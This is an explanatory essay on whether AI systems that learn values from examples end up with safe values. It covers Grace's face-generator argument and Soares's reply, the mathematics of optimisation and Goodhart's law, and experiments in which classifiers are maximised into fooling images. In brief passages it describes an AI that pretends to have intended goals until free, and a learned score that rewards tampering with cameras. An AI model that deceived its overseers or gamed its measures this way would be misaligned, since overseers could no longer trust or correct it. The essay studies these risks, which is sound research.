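# What the ordinary outputs of image and text generators show about the values AI systems learn

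## The face-generator argument and the reply to it

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people want. Nobody can write down everything people want, so developers train systems on examples of human writing and judgement and hope the result is close enough. Researchers have long disagreed about how close it must be. Some hold that nearly right values, in a system powerful enough to act on them thoroughly, would still lead to a future that people would find worthless. Others doubt this, partly because of what image and text generators produce. A program that has learned from photographs what faces look like produces ordinary faces, so perhaps a system that learned human values from examples would also end up with ordinary values.

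### Generators and classifiers

A generator is a model trained to produce new examples like those in its training data. One trained on portraits produces portraits of people who never existed. A classifier instead takes an existing input and scores how well it fits a category, such as "cat" or "face".

Most image generators have been either generative adversarial networks or diffusion models. A generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, trains two networks against each other. One turns random numbers into images, and the other, the discriminator, scores each image as real or fake. Training pushes the first network to make images that the discriminator scores as real, and developers normally keep only that network afterward. To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real pictures and train the model to predict the noise they added.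 To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until an image remains.

Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn* (2025) describes how language models are trained to generate text. The network begins with random connections and produces nonsense. It then predicts how real passages continue, one word at a time, and after each guess the training procedure compares the guess with the actual text and adjusts the connections slightly.

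People usually run generators by sampling, which means drawing an output at random in proportion to the probability the model gives it. The kinds of output that sampling usually yields are the model's typical outputs, and they are not averages of the training data. According to Le Random's *A Mean Defense*, an editorial on AI art, a model that has learned where eyes, noses and mouths belong will produce separate faces that vary in skin tone, expression, hairstyle and lighting, not one blurred face.

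A classifier doesn't make images, but anyone with access to one can use it to find them with a search program. The program starts from a picture, changes the pixels a little, keeps the changes that raise the classifier's score for a chosen category, and repeats. Maximising means searching in this way for the single output that a score rates highest. If the search starts from a photograph of a panda and aims for the category "gibbon", it can end with a picture that any person would still call a panda but that the classifier labels a gibbon. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, meaning an input built by search to make a model misclassify something people classify easily.

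### Value fragility

The pessimistic side of the dispute goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he argued that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals would "contain almost nothing of worth". His best-known illustration is boredom. Suppose someone describes to a very powerful system everything that makes a moment of life good, but forgets that people tire of repetition. The system finds the moment that scores highest by that description and, because nothing in the description rewards variety, repeats it for as long as its resources last. Hardly anybody would want that future, even though the description left out only one thing.

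Value fragility is the claim that slightly wrong values, strongly optimised, lead to outcomes of almost no worth. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it more carefully, as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. His definition leaves open how bad the other directions are. Both versions depend on strong optimisation. Without it, a similar mistake can have mild results, as when someone forgets about boredom while planning a dinner party and the dinner is dull.

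### Grace's argument from faces

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-run consequences of AI, used faces to argue against this claim in a 2019 post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*. She objected that in each illustration of the claim, a person tries to define a good future, much as a philosopher defines a term, and forgets boredom or consciousness. She compared this with specifying a face by hand and forgetting to say that faces have nostrils. A modern machine-learning system also has an imperfect impression of a face, but the faces it produces would mostly look right. She thought that even a handwritten description might come fairly close if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it, rather than one writer spending an hour, as in the usual illustration.

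In the same post, Grace questioned the illustrations' assumption that a single system abruptly takes over the world and keeps its values for ever. If AI spreads gradually, people can go on modifying it, and the outcome depends on whether they correct its errors faster than its influence grows. Grace observed that companies, political processes and a few strange individuals already pursue aims that diverge from what most people want, and that law and social pressure more or less hold them in check. She called whether correction would win an empirical question about the size of different effects, and said she had not seen much analysis of it.

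Three years later, Grace (2022) sharpened the comparison in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps she saw in the usual argument for existential risk from AI. She wrote that one could call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose suddenly stops looking like a typical face, but she questioned whether a system that learns to imitate faces makes that kind of error. She pointed to This Person Does Not Exist, a website of generated portraits, and reported that almost none of its faces were blatantly misshapen, though she had once seen one made of neon green goo. She included eight examples, which she said she had not cherry-picked. An adult writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Grace guessed that writing values down this way had looked closer to the plan in 2009 than it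 did once deep learning arrived.

Yudkowsky's example sets one component of human values to zero. Grace accepted that value does not survive this, and denied that it tells us much about a slight shift in the components, which is the error to expect from a system that learned from a mass of data. She also said that she could not describe a small shift that would be a disaster. Would it be a slightly different concept of justice, or a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy? Put together, the two posts give an argument of five steps:

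1. The standard illustrations of value fragility involve omission: a person describes human values from memory and leaves out a whole component.
2. Machine learning rarely errs by omission. A model that learns from many examples includes the components and gets their details a little wrong, as generated faces show.
3. AI systems will get their values by learning from examples, so those values will differ from human ones by small errors of learning.
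4. Value survives small errors. People differ in their values, and one person may reach different conclusions depending on how a period of reflection happens to go, so a whole region of values is good enough.
5. AI systems will therefore probably end up with values inside that region.

Grace qualified most steps of this argument with "plausibly" or "my guess". She also named a case in which it fails. Training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to act on others, and its values could then differ from ours by any amount. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 page whose primary author is Grace, grants that some amount of divergence probably does mean catastrophe. It leaves open how large that amount is and whether a system trained to match a person would come anywhere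 near it.

The evidence for the claim about machine learning's errors was informal. Eight images are too few to establish an error rate, since a generator that botched three faces in ten would still produce eight good ones in a row about one time in seventeen. The website's generator also had a fairly easy task, because Nvidia's researchers had trained it on portraits cropped and aligned so that the eyes and mouth fell in roughly the same place. The diffusion models released to the public in the same year as Grace's list had to draw whole people in any pose, and they became notorious for hands with six or seven fingers. A sixth finger is still a far smaller error than a world of one endlessly repeated moment. But it is neither a forgotten component nor a slight error of detail, which suggests that the split between omissions and small errors is less clean than a page of portraits makes it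 look.

### The same argument with text

English speakers put adjectives in a fairly strict order, saying "big red barn" rather than "red big barn", but few native speakers could state the rule. Language models also learn the order without anyone programming it in. They learn it by predicting text, largely from how often particular words occur together, though they also get the order right for combinations that never appeared in their training text. For an optimist, this is a better parallel to values than faces are, because people also follow their values without being able to write them out.

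*Fragility of value vs LLMs* (large language models), a forum discussion from April 2022, extended the argument from grammar to morals. It speculates that a later language model, further trained on moral opinions, could read a description of a possible world and do a decent job of predicting whether a human would find it more beautiful than today's world. It also speculates that the model's answers to trolley problems, the dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, would be messy in roughly the way people's answers are.

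One participant objected that understanding a value differs from having it. A superintelligent machine that cared only about paperclips could know exactly what people want and go on making paperclips. The author answered that engineers could make the language model the goal by using its verdicts as the score that a more powerful system tries to raise, so that understanding a value would amount to having it. This met the objection, but a different participant replied that adversarial examples are roughly the present-day form of the fragility argument, because a strong enough optimiser will find the worlds that the language model misjudges. The author had admitted this weakness at the start and hoped that models would grow more robust with more computing power. According to another reply, the outcome depends on whether systems' ability to plan grows faster than the difficulty of finding adversarial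 examples.

### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, made much the same objection to the faces in a tweet, asking people to wake him "when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". When someone asked what he meant, he said he had understood Grace to be saying that AI systems can figure out what a face is. He agreed that they can, but said that if you ask such a system for the most face-like thing possible, the result does not look much like a human face. He called this one of many objections, and also questioned whether anyone can aim a system at a human concept in the first place.

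A commenter on *But exactly how complex and fragile* had raised this worry before the tweet, predicting that any maximiser would find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them.

"Most face-like" turned out to be ambiguous. One reader took it to mean the face that a generator rates most probable. Setting all of a generative adversarial network's random inputs to zero produces something close to this, and when the reader tried it with a version of StyleGAN, Nvidia's face generator, the result was a normal face. Others replied that Soares meant the image that scores highest with a discriminator or a classifier, and that this is the reading that matters for a system pursuing a goal, just as a person who wants to write a really good essay isn't trying to write the most probable one. One of them predicted that the discriminator's top-scoring image would look at least as weird as the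 dreamlike pictures people had already made by increasing the activity inside image classifiers, but said this was an untested guess.

### Three questions in one exchange

Grace and Soares mostly did not contradict each other. Their exchange mixes three questions: whether a system has the concept, what the concept's maximum is, and whether an agent would seek that maximum.

Generated faces are good evidence that a system can have the concept of a face, and Soares conceded this. It is less clear whether values are like faces. Ronny Fernandez, whose question on Twitter had prompted the tweet, noted that people recognise faces perfectly but not good worlds. Training data could therefore contain awful plans that look wonderful to the people labelling them, and a model that learned from those labels would learn the mistake. A reader commenting under Grace's list added that values can be seen only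 through behaviour, which includes errors and accidents, and that it is much harder to test whether a system grasps them than whether it can draw a face.

In comments on the 2019 post, John Wentsworth, an alignment researcher, had objected to the word "close". He argued that two descriptions of the good may look nearly identical to a person but lie far apart in a network's internal representation, or the reverse, and that nobody knows which measure of distance is right. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that machine learning is good at learning such measures, since learned rules for vision and speech work and the earlier handwritten ones were brittle. Wentsworth thought that learned rules work for prediction, but that this success does not carry over to values without a way to check that the rules match human concepts. After a long exchange they found that Shah was forecasting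 what would probably happen, while Wentsworth was asking what anyone could verify beforehand. Grace's argument is also a forecast, and what it predicted about concepts has held up fairly well.

Typical outputs reveal almost nothing about a concept's maximum, the input that scores highest on it, because sampling hardly ever produces that input. A generator can produce thousands of good faces while the highest-scoring image of a classifier trained on the same photographs is unrecognisable. An error that is small on average can be very large for a few peculiar images, and a search for the highest score favours images whose scores the error raises. Grace's distinction between omissions and small errors therefore gives much less protection against such a search. Human concepts may have strange maxima too. One commenter expected that a picture built to excite a particular person's face-detecting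 circuitry as strongly as possible would also look monstrous. If so, a strange maximum does not show that a concept is alien, and people manage with concepts whose maxima they never encounter.

Soares's reply therefore matters for AI systems only if agents look for whatever would excite their values most. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, denied that they do, arguing that an agent's values steer its choices without such a search. Grace also had doubts, because strict maximising is computationally intractable and every real agent falls short of it. She imagined a spectrum from an ordinary thermostat to one that buys research, influences the surrounding culture and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. A machine well short of that extreme, made of a huge number of reflexes, could keep a house tidy without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. One critic answered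 that where such systems vary, the more strongly goal-directed variants will win out. Grace thought that buyers would push the other way at least part of the time, since a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal without limit would be a bad product long before it caused a catastrophe.

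## Theory: sampling from a learned concept and maximising it

The result of a search for the most face-like image is a matter of probability, and in simple cases we can work it out with a little arithmetic. Whether an agent would ever run that search is a separate question about how agents behave.

Readers of Soares's tweet took "most face-like" to mean either the most probable image under a generator or the highest-scoring image under a classifier. In a space as large as the space of images, these differ from each other and from typical faces like the portraits in Grace's post, even when the models are perfect.

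### A correct classifier with a strange maximum

Bayes' rule connects the classifier's score with the generator's probabilities. Let x be an image. Then p(x | face) is the probability of that image among faces, which is what a face generator learns, p(x) is its probability among images of every sort, and p(face) is the share of all images that are faces. The rule is

p(face | x) = p(x | face) × p(face) / p(x)

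A classifier estimates the left-hand side. Since p(face) is the same for every image, the highest-scoring image is the one with the largest ratio of p(x | face) to p(x). This ratio can be high because an image is common among faces, or because it is rare among images in general. An image that almost never occurs anywhere can therefore score highest, as long as it is even rarer among non-faces than among faces.

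Suppose, to make this concrete, that an image is a single number. Faces follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, non-faces follow one with mean 3 and the same spread, and half of all images are faces. The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability that x is a face divided by the probability that it isn't, come out as a straight line:

log-odds = (x − 3)²/2 − x²/2 = 4.5 − 3x

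At x = 0, in the middle of the faces, the log-odds are 4.5, a probability of about 0.989. At x = 1.5 the probability is 0.5. At x = −10 the log-odds are 34.5, and the probability is about one part in a thousand trillion short of 1, yet only about one face in 10²³ lies at −10 or below. The score keeps rising as x falls, so a search for the maximum keeps moving to lower x until something stops it.

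The classifier is correct here, because if an image at −10 did come from one of the two groups, it almost certainly came from the faces. But whether an image came from the faces and whether it is a good example of a face are different questions, and they have the same answer only for ordinary images. More training data would not help, because there is no error to remove.

The outcome depends on what the classifier has to tell faces apart from. Suppose that one image in a hundred is junk, scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and that faces and non-faces share the rest equally. An image at −10 is now almost certainly junk, so a correct classifier scores it close to zero. The highest score, about 0.996, moves to roughly x = −0.9, which is an ordinary face. This is some reason for optimism, but junk covers a line much more easily than it covers the space of images, which has a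 dimension for every pixel, and a search can go off in any direction that the junk missed.

### From sampling to maximising by degrees

Sampling and maximising are the two ends of a scale. Take the generator's probability for each output, multiply it by a factor that grows with the output's score, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

new probability of x ∝ p(x | face) × exp(β × score of x)

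With β = 0 this is plain sampling. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs, and in the limit only the maximum is left. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call a system that follows this formula a Boltzmann optimiser and treat β (which they write as k) as an agent's optimising power.

In the one-number example, with the log-odds as the score, the formula moves the mean of the bell curve to −3β without changing its width. At β = 1 the outputs centre on −3, and only about one face in 740 falls below that value. At β = 3 they centre on −9.

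The formula also describes a common way of training language models. Developers often train a model to raise a learned score while penalising it for moving too far from the model it started as. They usually measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the new model makes its outputs than the original did. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The best possible trade-off between score and divergence always has the form above, a result that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses in its proofs. A lighter penalty corresponds to a larger β. In the example, moving the mean to −3β gives a divergence of 4.5β² nats.

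A cruder method needs no training at all: draw n outputs from the generator and keep the one with the highest score. For this procedure to return a particular output, at least one of the n draws must produce it, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance on a single draw. No output can therefore become more than n times as probable as it was, and the divergence cannot exceed log n. Best-of-n sampling in the example gives these results:

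| Draws (n) | Average x of the highest-scoring draw | β with the same average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | −1.77 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | 1.08 |
| 1,000,000 | −4.86 | 1.62 |

To reach an average of −10, the procedure would need a divergence of at least 50 nats, which requires at least e⁵⁰ draws, or about 5 × 10²¹. A search program that follows the slope of the score reaches −10 in a few steps.

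The same cap limits accidents. If one output in a million is disastrous, the best of a thousand draws is disastrous at most one time in a thousand, however high disasters score. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016), a proposed design that picks randomly from the top fraction of actions, has a similar guarantee, and Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to prefer designs of this kind. But a system that can make an output only a thousand times more probable will rarely find outputs that the starting model would produce once in a trillion tries, and some of those may be the discoveries people wanted from it.

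The value of β means little without the units of the score. If the score in the example were the probability of being a face instead of the log-odds, an ordinary face at 0 would already score 0.989 out of a possible 1. Moving would gain almost nothing, and even at β = 1,000 the most likely output would be only at about −1.1. With the log-odds, β = 1 was enough to reach −3. A reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score outputs and then used as a training target, usually works more like the log-odds. The difference between two outputs' rewards represents the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other, and it has no upper limit.

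### Why the most probable output can look odd

Reading "most face-like" as "most probable" needs no classifier, but it is less safe than it sounds, because the most probable output can be very different from a typical one. Suppose you flip a coin a thousand times, and it lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most probable single sequence is a thousand heads, since every tail makes a sequence less probable, but nobody will ever see it. Real sequences have about 600 heads, because there are so many such sequences that together they have almost all of the probability.

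Image generators have the same feature. StyleGAN, the face generator in the forum test described earlier, starts from a list of 512 random numbers, called a latent, each drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0. The most probable list is all zeros. But the square of each number averages 1, so the squares add up to about 512 and a typical list lies about √512, or 22.6, from the centre. The distance varies little, and hardly any list comes closer than 20. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video generators, describes such noise as a thin shell around a centre that has the highest density but is almost never sampled.

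The person who set StyleGAN's latent to all zeros got a normal face. The result is informative because the generator produced a sensible image from a latent it almost never receives, but it doesn't show what the most probable image looks like. A generator maps some regions of its latent space to nearly identical images and spreads others over more varied ones, so the most probable latent need not produce the most probable image. Another commenter made this point, suggested repeating the test with a generator that can also map images back to latents, and expected the result to hold.

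Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked directly for a diffusion model's most probable images by building a sampler that steers toward them. Using a model trained on small photographs, they compared the sampler's images with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and none of the ordinary samples was more probable. Larger models trained on faces and churches gave the same result. The highly probable images from these larger models were blank, cartoon-like or blurred, depending on how early the steering began, although the training data contained no cartoons.

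In a second experiment, Karczewski and colleagues blurred real photographs of faces and measured the probability that the model gave them. Blurring always raised the probability, and stronger blurring raised it more. Images that compressed to smaller files also had higher probability, with a correlation of 97 percent. The reason is the same as in the coin example. A detailed portrait shows one of an enormous number of possible arrangements of hairs, and the probability is divided among all of them. A smooth portrait has far fewer possible variations, so each one can get a larger share.

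The person who ran the zero-latent test thought it would also work for diffusion models, but showed only the StyleGAN picture. Later evidence makes that doubtful. In *Devil is in the Details*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) found that as a diffusion model's starting noise shrinks toward zero, the picture keeps its subject but loses detail. Moving toward zero raised the probability of the resulting picture for 97 percent of the starting points they tested on one model, and for all of them on another. Pictures of extremely low probability were broken, while pictures of extremely high probability looked like sketches or blurs. *Flow to the Mode* (2025), a paper on image compression, similarly found that shrinking the noise kept making reconstructed images more accurate pixel by pixel, but past a certain point they looked less realistic.

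These pictures are only mildly strange. The blurred faces are still faces, and nothing in the experiments resembles the monsters that people expect from maximising a classifier's score. Still, the generator's ordinary outputs gave no hint of the cartoons.

Text behaves the same way. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Ari Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, continue a passage by searching for highly probable text. It began repeating the name of a Mexican university. Each repetition of a phrase raised the probability the model gave to repeating it again, so the loop continued. Sampling freely had the opposite problem, because the model gave a little probability to each of thousands of unsuitable words and sooner or later picked one. Holtzman and colleagues recommended sampling only from the smallest set of next words that together hold most of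 the probability. Good text from language models therefore usually comes from sampling with the least probable words excluded.

### Learned values that are slightly wrong

The score in the one-number example was exactly right, but learned values will contain errors. Goodhart's law concerns what happens when a flawed measure is strongly optimised. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in work on monetary policy, and its usual wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes several forms, two of which matter here.

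In the extremal form, a measure tracks a goal over the ordinary range of cases but stops doing so in the unusual cases where the measure is very high. In the example with faces at 0, a higher score goes with a more ordinary face between 3 and 0, and with a stranger one past 0. In the adversarial form, somebody with different aims learns what the measure is and arranges to do well on it, as when the owner of a worthless website fills it with words that a search engine rewards. Adversarial examples, despite their name, don't require such a person, because any search that raises the score can find them. The face argument is mostly about the extremal form. Grace's exception to her own argument, a system that pretends to have the intended goals, belongs to the adversarial form.

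A reassuring result limits the damage when errors are small everywhere. Let V be the true value of each outcome and U the learned value, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. An agent picks the outcome a that maximises U, while the truly best outcome is b. Then V(a) is at least U(a) − ε, because the learned value is off by at most ε. U(a) is at least U(b), because the agent chose a. And U(b) is at least V(b) − ε. Putting these together,

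V(a) ≥ V(b) − 2ε

The agent's choice is worse than the best one by at most 2ε, no matter how powerful the agent is. If AI systems' values differ from human values by a modest amount on every outcome, as two decent people's values do, then Grace is right that nothing terrible follows.

The bound holds only if errors are small everywhere, whereas training and testing show that they are small on average, over the kinds of cases somebody collected. One reply to Grace accepted the bound but objected that the errors to worry about are of a different kind. A learned scoring function might be almost right about every ordinary situation and also give its highest score to one in which somebody has tampered with the cameras so that all looks well. A maximiser would choose that situation, however small the average error.

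Cross and colleagues worked out how small the share of wrong cases must be to rule out catastrophe. In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, humans give each state a value from 0 to 1, and developers guarantee only that the agent's values differ from the human ones on at most a given fraction of states. They call the agent's values catastrophic if human value falls to its minimum as optimising power grows without limit, whichever optimisation method the agent uses. If humans give no state a value of 1, a single wrong state can make the agent's values catastrophic.

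Their illustration is a railway junction where two trains approach and an agent sets two switches. Humans value the setting that lets both trains go straight at 0.9, the two that send one train onto a needless turn at 0.7 and 0.4, and the one that makes the trains collide at 0. The agent agrees on the first three but values the collision at 1, so it crashes the trains when it picks the setting it values most. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and the agent could be right about 1,023 of them and still choose the worst.

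A second theorem gives more reason for optimism, because it implies that the fragility of value depends partly on how many states humans rate as perfect. If there are many, catastrophic values must be wrong about all of them as well as about a catastrophic state, since otherwise the agent might settle on a perfect one. In a world of 1,000 states, of which 200 are perfect, that takes 201 errors.

These theorems show what can pass a test, but not what training tends to produce. An agent that has learned about railways from data would need a peculiar gap in its knowledge to rate a collision above every safe setting while judging the other settings correctly. Cross and colleagues find that in a world that varies continuously, catastrophic values can pass however strict the test is, but there too they prove only that such values exist. The theorems do show that safety can't be inferred from a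 low error rate alone. An argument for safety also needs a claim about which errors learning systems make.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Kwa and colleagues showed that the KL penalty can keep a model close to the ordinary outputs where its reward model is accurate, but only for some kinds of error in the reward. They write the learned reward as the true quality plus an error, and ask what happens to true quality when training raises the reward subject to the penalty. The answer depends on the tail of the error, which means how quickly very large errors become rare. They become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of losses in financial markets.

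Suppose the rewards of the starting model's outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Raising the average reward by 10 then requires a divergence of at least 50 nats from the starting model, which is a very large departure. Now suppose the rewards have a heavy tail, with a 1/t³ chance of a reward above t. Rewards above a million then turn up once in 10¹⁸ outputs. A model that produces them once in 100,000 outputs raises its average reward by at least 10, but its divergence is only about 0.0003 nats because its behaviour is otherwise unchanged. A higher threshold allows the same gain with as little divergence as one likes. The theorem generalises this example. If the reward has a heavy tail, some policy gets an average reward above any given target while keeping its divergence below any given limit.

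If the heavy tail comes from the error, the reward goes to infinity while the true quality of the model's outputs stays almost the same as the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although it is milder than the railway example because the optimisation is useless rather than ruinous. They also note that training may not find these policies, because there are others with high reward and a large divergence from the starting model.

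If the error has light tails and is independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then true quality rises without limit as the penalty shrinks. Maximising an imperfect reward can therefore work. But the error must be independent of true quality, and it isn't enough for it to have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve, and the reward is exact except for outputs of middling quality, between −1 and 1, where it adds a random error that averages zero and has twice the spread of the bell curve. The highest rewards then go almost entirely to middling outputs with lucky errors, and selecting ever more strictly for reward never lifts the average true quality above 1.

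Kwa and colleagues then tested two small open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score very highly. The best text they found was so improbable that a chat model producing it once in a hundred outputs would have had a KL divergence of about 13 nats from its original behaviour, for an increase in average reward of about 0.02. On this evidence the heavy-tail failure was not a danger for those models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts and both models are small by the standards of 2026.

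Yet earlier experiments had found that optimising language models hard against a learned reward eventually makes their outputs worse. If the tails of the reward error are light, this finding needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward may themselves make an answer bad. In that case, light tails protect against this much less than the theorem seems to imply.

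Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a gloomier conclusion from related mathematics. In the results they review, the effect of optimising a measure depends on whether the measure's error or the true goal has the heavier tail. If the goal does, optimising keeps helping. As the error's tail grows heavier, optimising first becomes useless and then harmful, so that more of the measure means less of the goal. They think harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences have many dimensions that no measure constrains, and the error can grow along any of them. They want a fixed limit on optimisation because nobody can tell in advance when optimising will start to do harm.

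The mathematical results hold for particular families of distributions, so any claim about what happens by default depends on a judgement about which family real systems resemble. Too little is known to establish or rule out heavy-tailed errors in those systems. A developer can at least raise the optimisation pressure gradually and have people judge the outputs at each step. This reveals the point at which outputs start getting worse, unless the errors that inflate the score also mislead the judges.

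## Experiments: images optimised to score highest with a classifier

A commenter on Grace's 2019 post proposed testing whether learned concepts have sensible maxima by finding the image that a classifier rates most cat-like and seeing whether people would call it a cat. If they would, then by analogy a learned idea of utopia might have a decent maximum too. The commenter suspected that existing research had already shown they would not, which was roughly right for the work of that time. Researchers had been running such searches for years, mostly to find out what their networks had learned. Other results are more encouraging, because the highest-scoring image depends a great deal on how people train the classifier and run the search.

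### Gradient ascent on pixels

The usual search method is gradient ascent. Fleuret, in *Optimizing inputs*, a set of slides from a course on deep learning, gives the procedure in about fifteen lines of code. His classifier is VGG16, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Each image is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colour values per pixel, so to the program it is a list of 150,528 numbers. The search goes like this:

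1. Fill the image with faint random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off the score for the chosen category, such as "paper towel".
3. Work backward through the network to find the gradient, which gives, for each of the 150,528 numbers, how fast the score would rise if that number rose a little.
4. Change every number slightly in the direction that raises the score.
5. Go back to step 2. Fleuret's program makes 250 rounds.

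Zack Davis, who reviewed much of this research in his 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, points out that training a network uses the same calculation. This search adjusts the picture and keeps the network fixed, while training does the reverse. Anyone who can train a classifier in the standard way can therefore also search for the images that score highest with it.

The search is powerful because tiny changes to many numbers add up. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If each number moves by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each move adds 0.0001 to the score, for a total of about 15. If the score is a log-odds, that raises even odds to more than three million to one. If each number instead moves by 0.01 in a random direction, the gains and losses mostly cancel,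 and the score typically shifts by about 0.04.

Fleuret's slides show the same contrast in a real network. He started with a photograph of a Weimaraner dog and ran a few steps of gradient ascent to increase the error of AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier. The network's label changed to Labrador retriever, then brush kangaroo, then sundial. The picture had changed by about 1 percent, measured as a distance between pixel values, and looked the same to a person. He then took 1,000 random images, each twice as far from the original photograph as the altered one was, and the label never changed. A tester who used only random changes would have judged the classifier reliable.

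### Fooling images

Fleuret's dog still looked like a dog, but Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, did without a photograph and searched for images that resembled nothing at all but that a classifier labelled with near certainty. In most of their experiments they used an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. The program stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each category. It repeatedly picks one of these images, alters it at random, and runs the classifier on the result. If the new image scores higher than the stored one in any category, it replaces the stored one.

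The researchers tried two ways of building images. In one, each pixel mutated independently. In the other, a small program computed each pixel's colour from its position, so a single mutation could alter the whole picture, and the images tended to be symmetrical and have repeated patterns. They tested both methods on a classifier of handwritten digits with an error rate below 1 percent and on a version of AlexNet trained on 1.3 million photographs. Confidence here means the probability that the network gave to the category.

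| Classifier | How the search built images | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixel by pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Pixel by pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

None of the images the search made for the digits looked like digits. Nguyen and colleagues had thought this might be because the digit collection had only 60,000 training images, and the pixel-by-pixel search did work less well on the photograph classifier. But it still reached 99 percent confidence in 45 of the thousand categories, with pictures that look like television static. In the typical category, the pattern-based search scored about as high as real photographs do, again with images people would not recognise.

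The method could have produced recognisable pictures. On a website called PicBreeder, people had used the same pattern-based encoding and chosen by eye which images would become parents of the next generation. They bred pictures that both people and the ImageNet classifier could name, whereas selecting for the classifier's score did not produce such pictures.

The fooling images had features associated with their labels. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, "baseball" had red stitching on white, and "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Someone who hears the label can often work out which features produced the score. Nguyen and colleagues explained that the search needs only features that distinguish a category from the others, not everything a typical member has. Similarly, in the earlier one-number example, a correct classifier gave its highest scores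 to points far from any ordinary face.

Many of the images also repeated one element. When the researchers deleted some of the copies by hand, the classifier's confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had been raising the score. They concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features instead of the overall structure of an object. This fits a recollection in *damiensnyder's shortform*, where the forum user damiensnyder wrote that the maximum-score cats he had seen looked like mutant cats with three faces and five eyes. He named no classifier or method, so this is an anecdote, but it describes the outcome that the 2019 commenter had asked about.

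The repetition is relevant to Grace's argument that models which learn from many examples rarely leave out a whole component. This classifier was trained on over a million examples, yet it lacked something like the rule that one set of buttons is enough. Its training data did little to teach it that rule, because there are hardly any photographs of remote controls with endless buttons. The missing rule resembles Yudkowsky's example of forgetting boredom, and so does the result, because the search kept adding more of one good thing.

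Dogs and cats were harder to fake than other categories. One possible reason is that ImageNet contains so many of them that the network overfitted them less, in which case more data would help. Another is that an image that scores as one breed of spaniel also scores as another, which splits the probability between them. With the digits, the researchers also added the fooling images to the training data under a separate label and trained a new network. It learned to reject those images, but a new search found others that fooled it, and the same thing happened through many rounds of retraining.

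### Adding a penalty for unrealistic images

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and Schubert (2017) tried to make pictures of what the parts of an image classifier respond to. Plain gradient ascent produced what they called "a kind of neural network optical illusion", full of noise and meaningless fine patterns. Fleuret shows the same thing with the images that most strongly activate VGG16's units for "bathtub" and "lipstick".

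His remedy is to subtract a penalty. Instead of the image x with the highest score f(x), the program looks for the one that maximises

f(x) − h(x)

where h(x) is large for unrealistic images. To compute h, the program blurs the image, subtracts the blurred version from the original, squares what remains and adds it all up. It then shrinks the image to half its size and repeats this until the image is only a few pixels across. A picture full of sharp speckle pays a heavy penalty at every size, and a smooth one pays little.

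With this penalty, the same network produces large structures that people can recognise, for categories such as box turtle, king crab, hourglass and Samoyed (a fluffy white dog). Fleuret concludes that a network trained only to classify has learned enough to generate images. The penalty contains no information about turtles, so the turtle-like features in the image came from the classifier.

The textbook chapter *Learned Features* lists several ways other researchers have achieved a similar effect. The program can shift, rotate or rescale the image a little before each step, so that a pattern that works only in one exact position doesn't raise the score. It can also penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or search only among pictures that a generator would make. Olah and Schubert report that remarkably simple methods were enough for the best visualisations of the time, and that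 the remaining flaws often came from optimisation problems with standard solutions.

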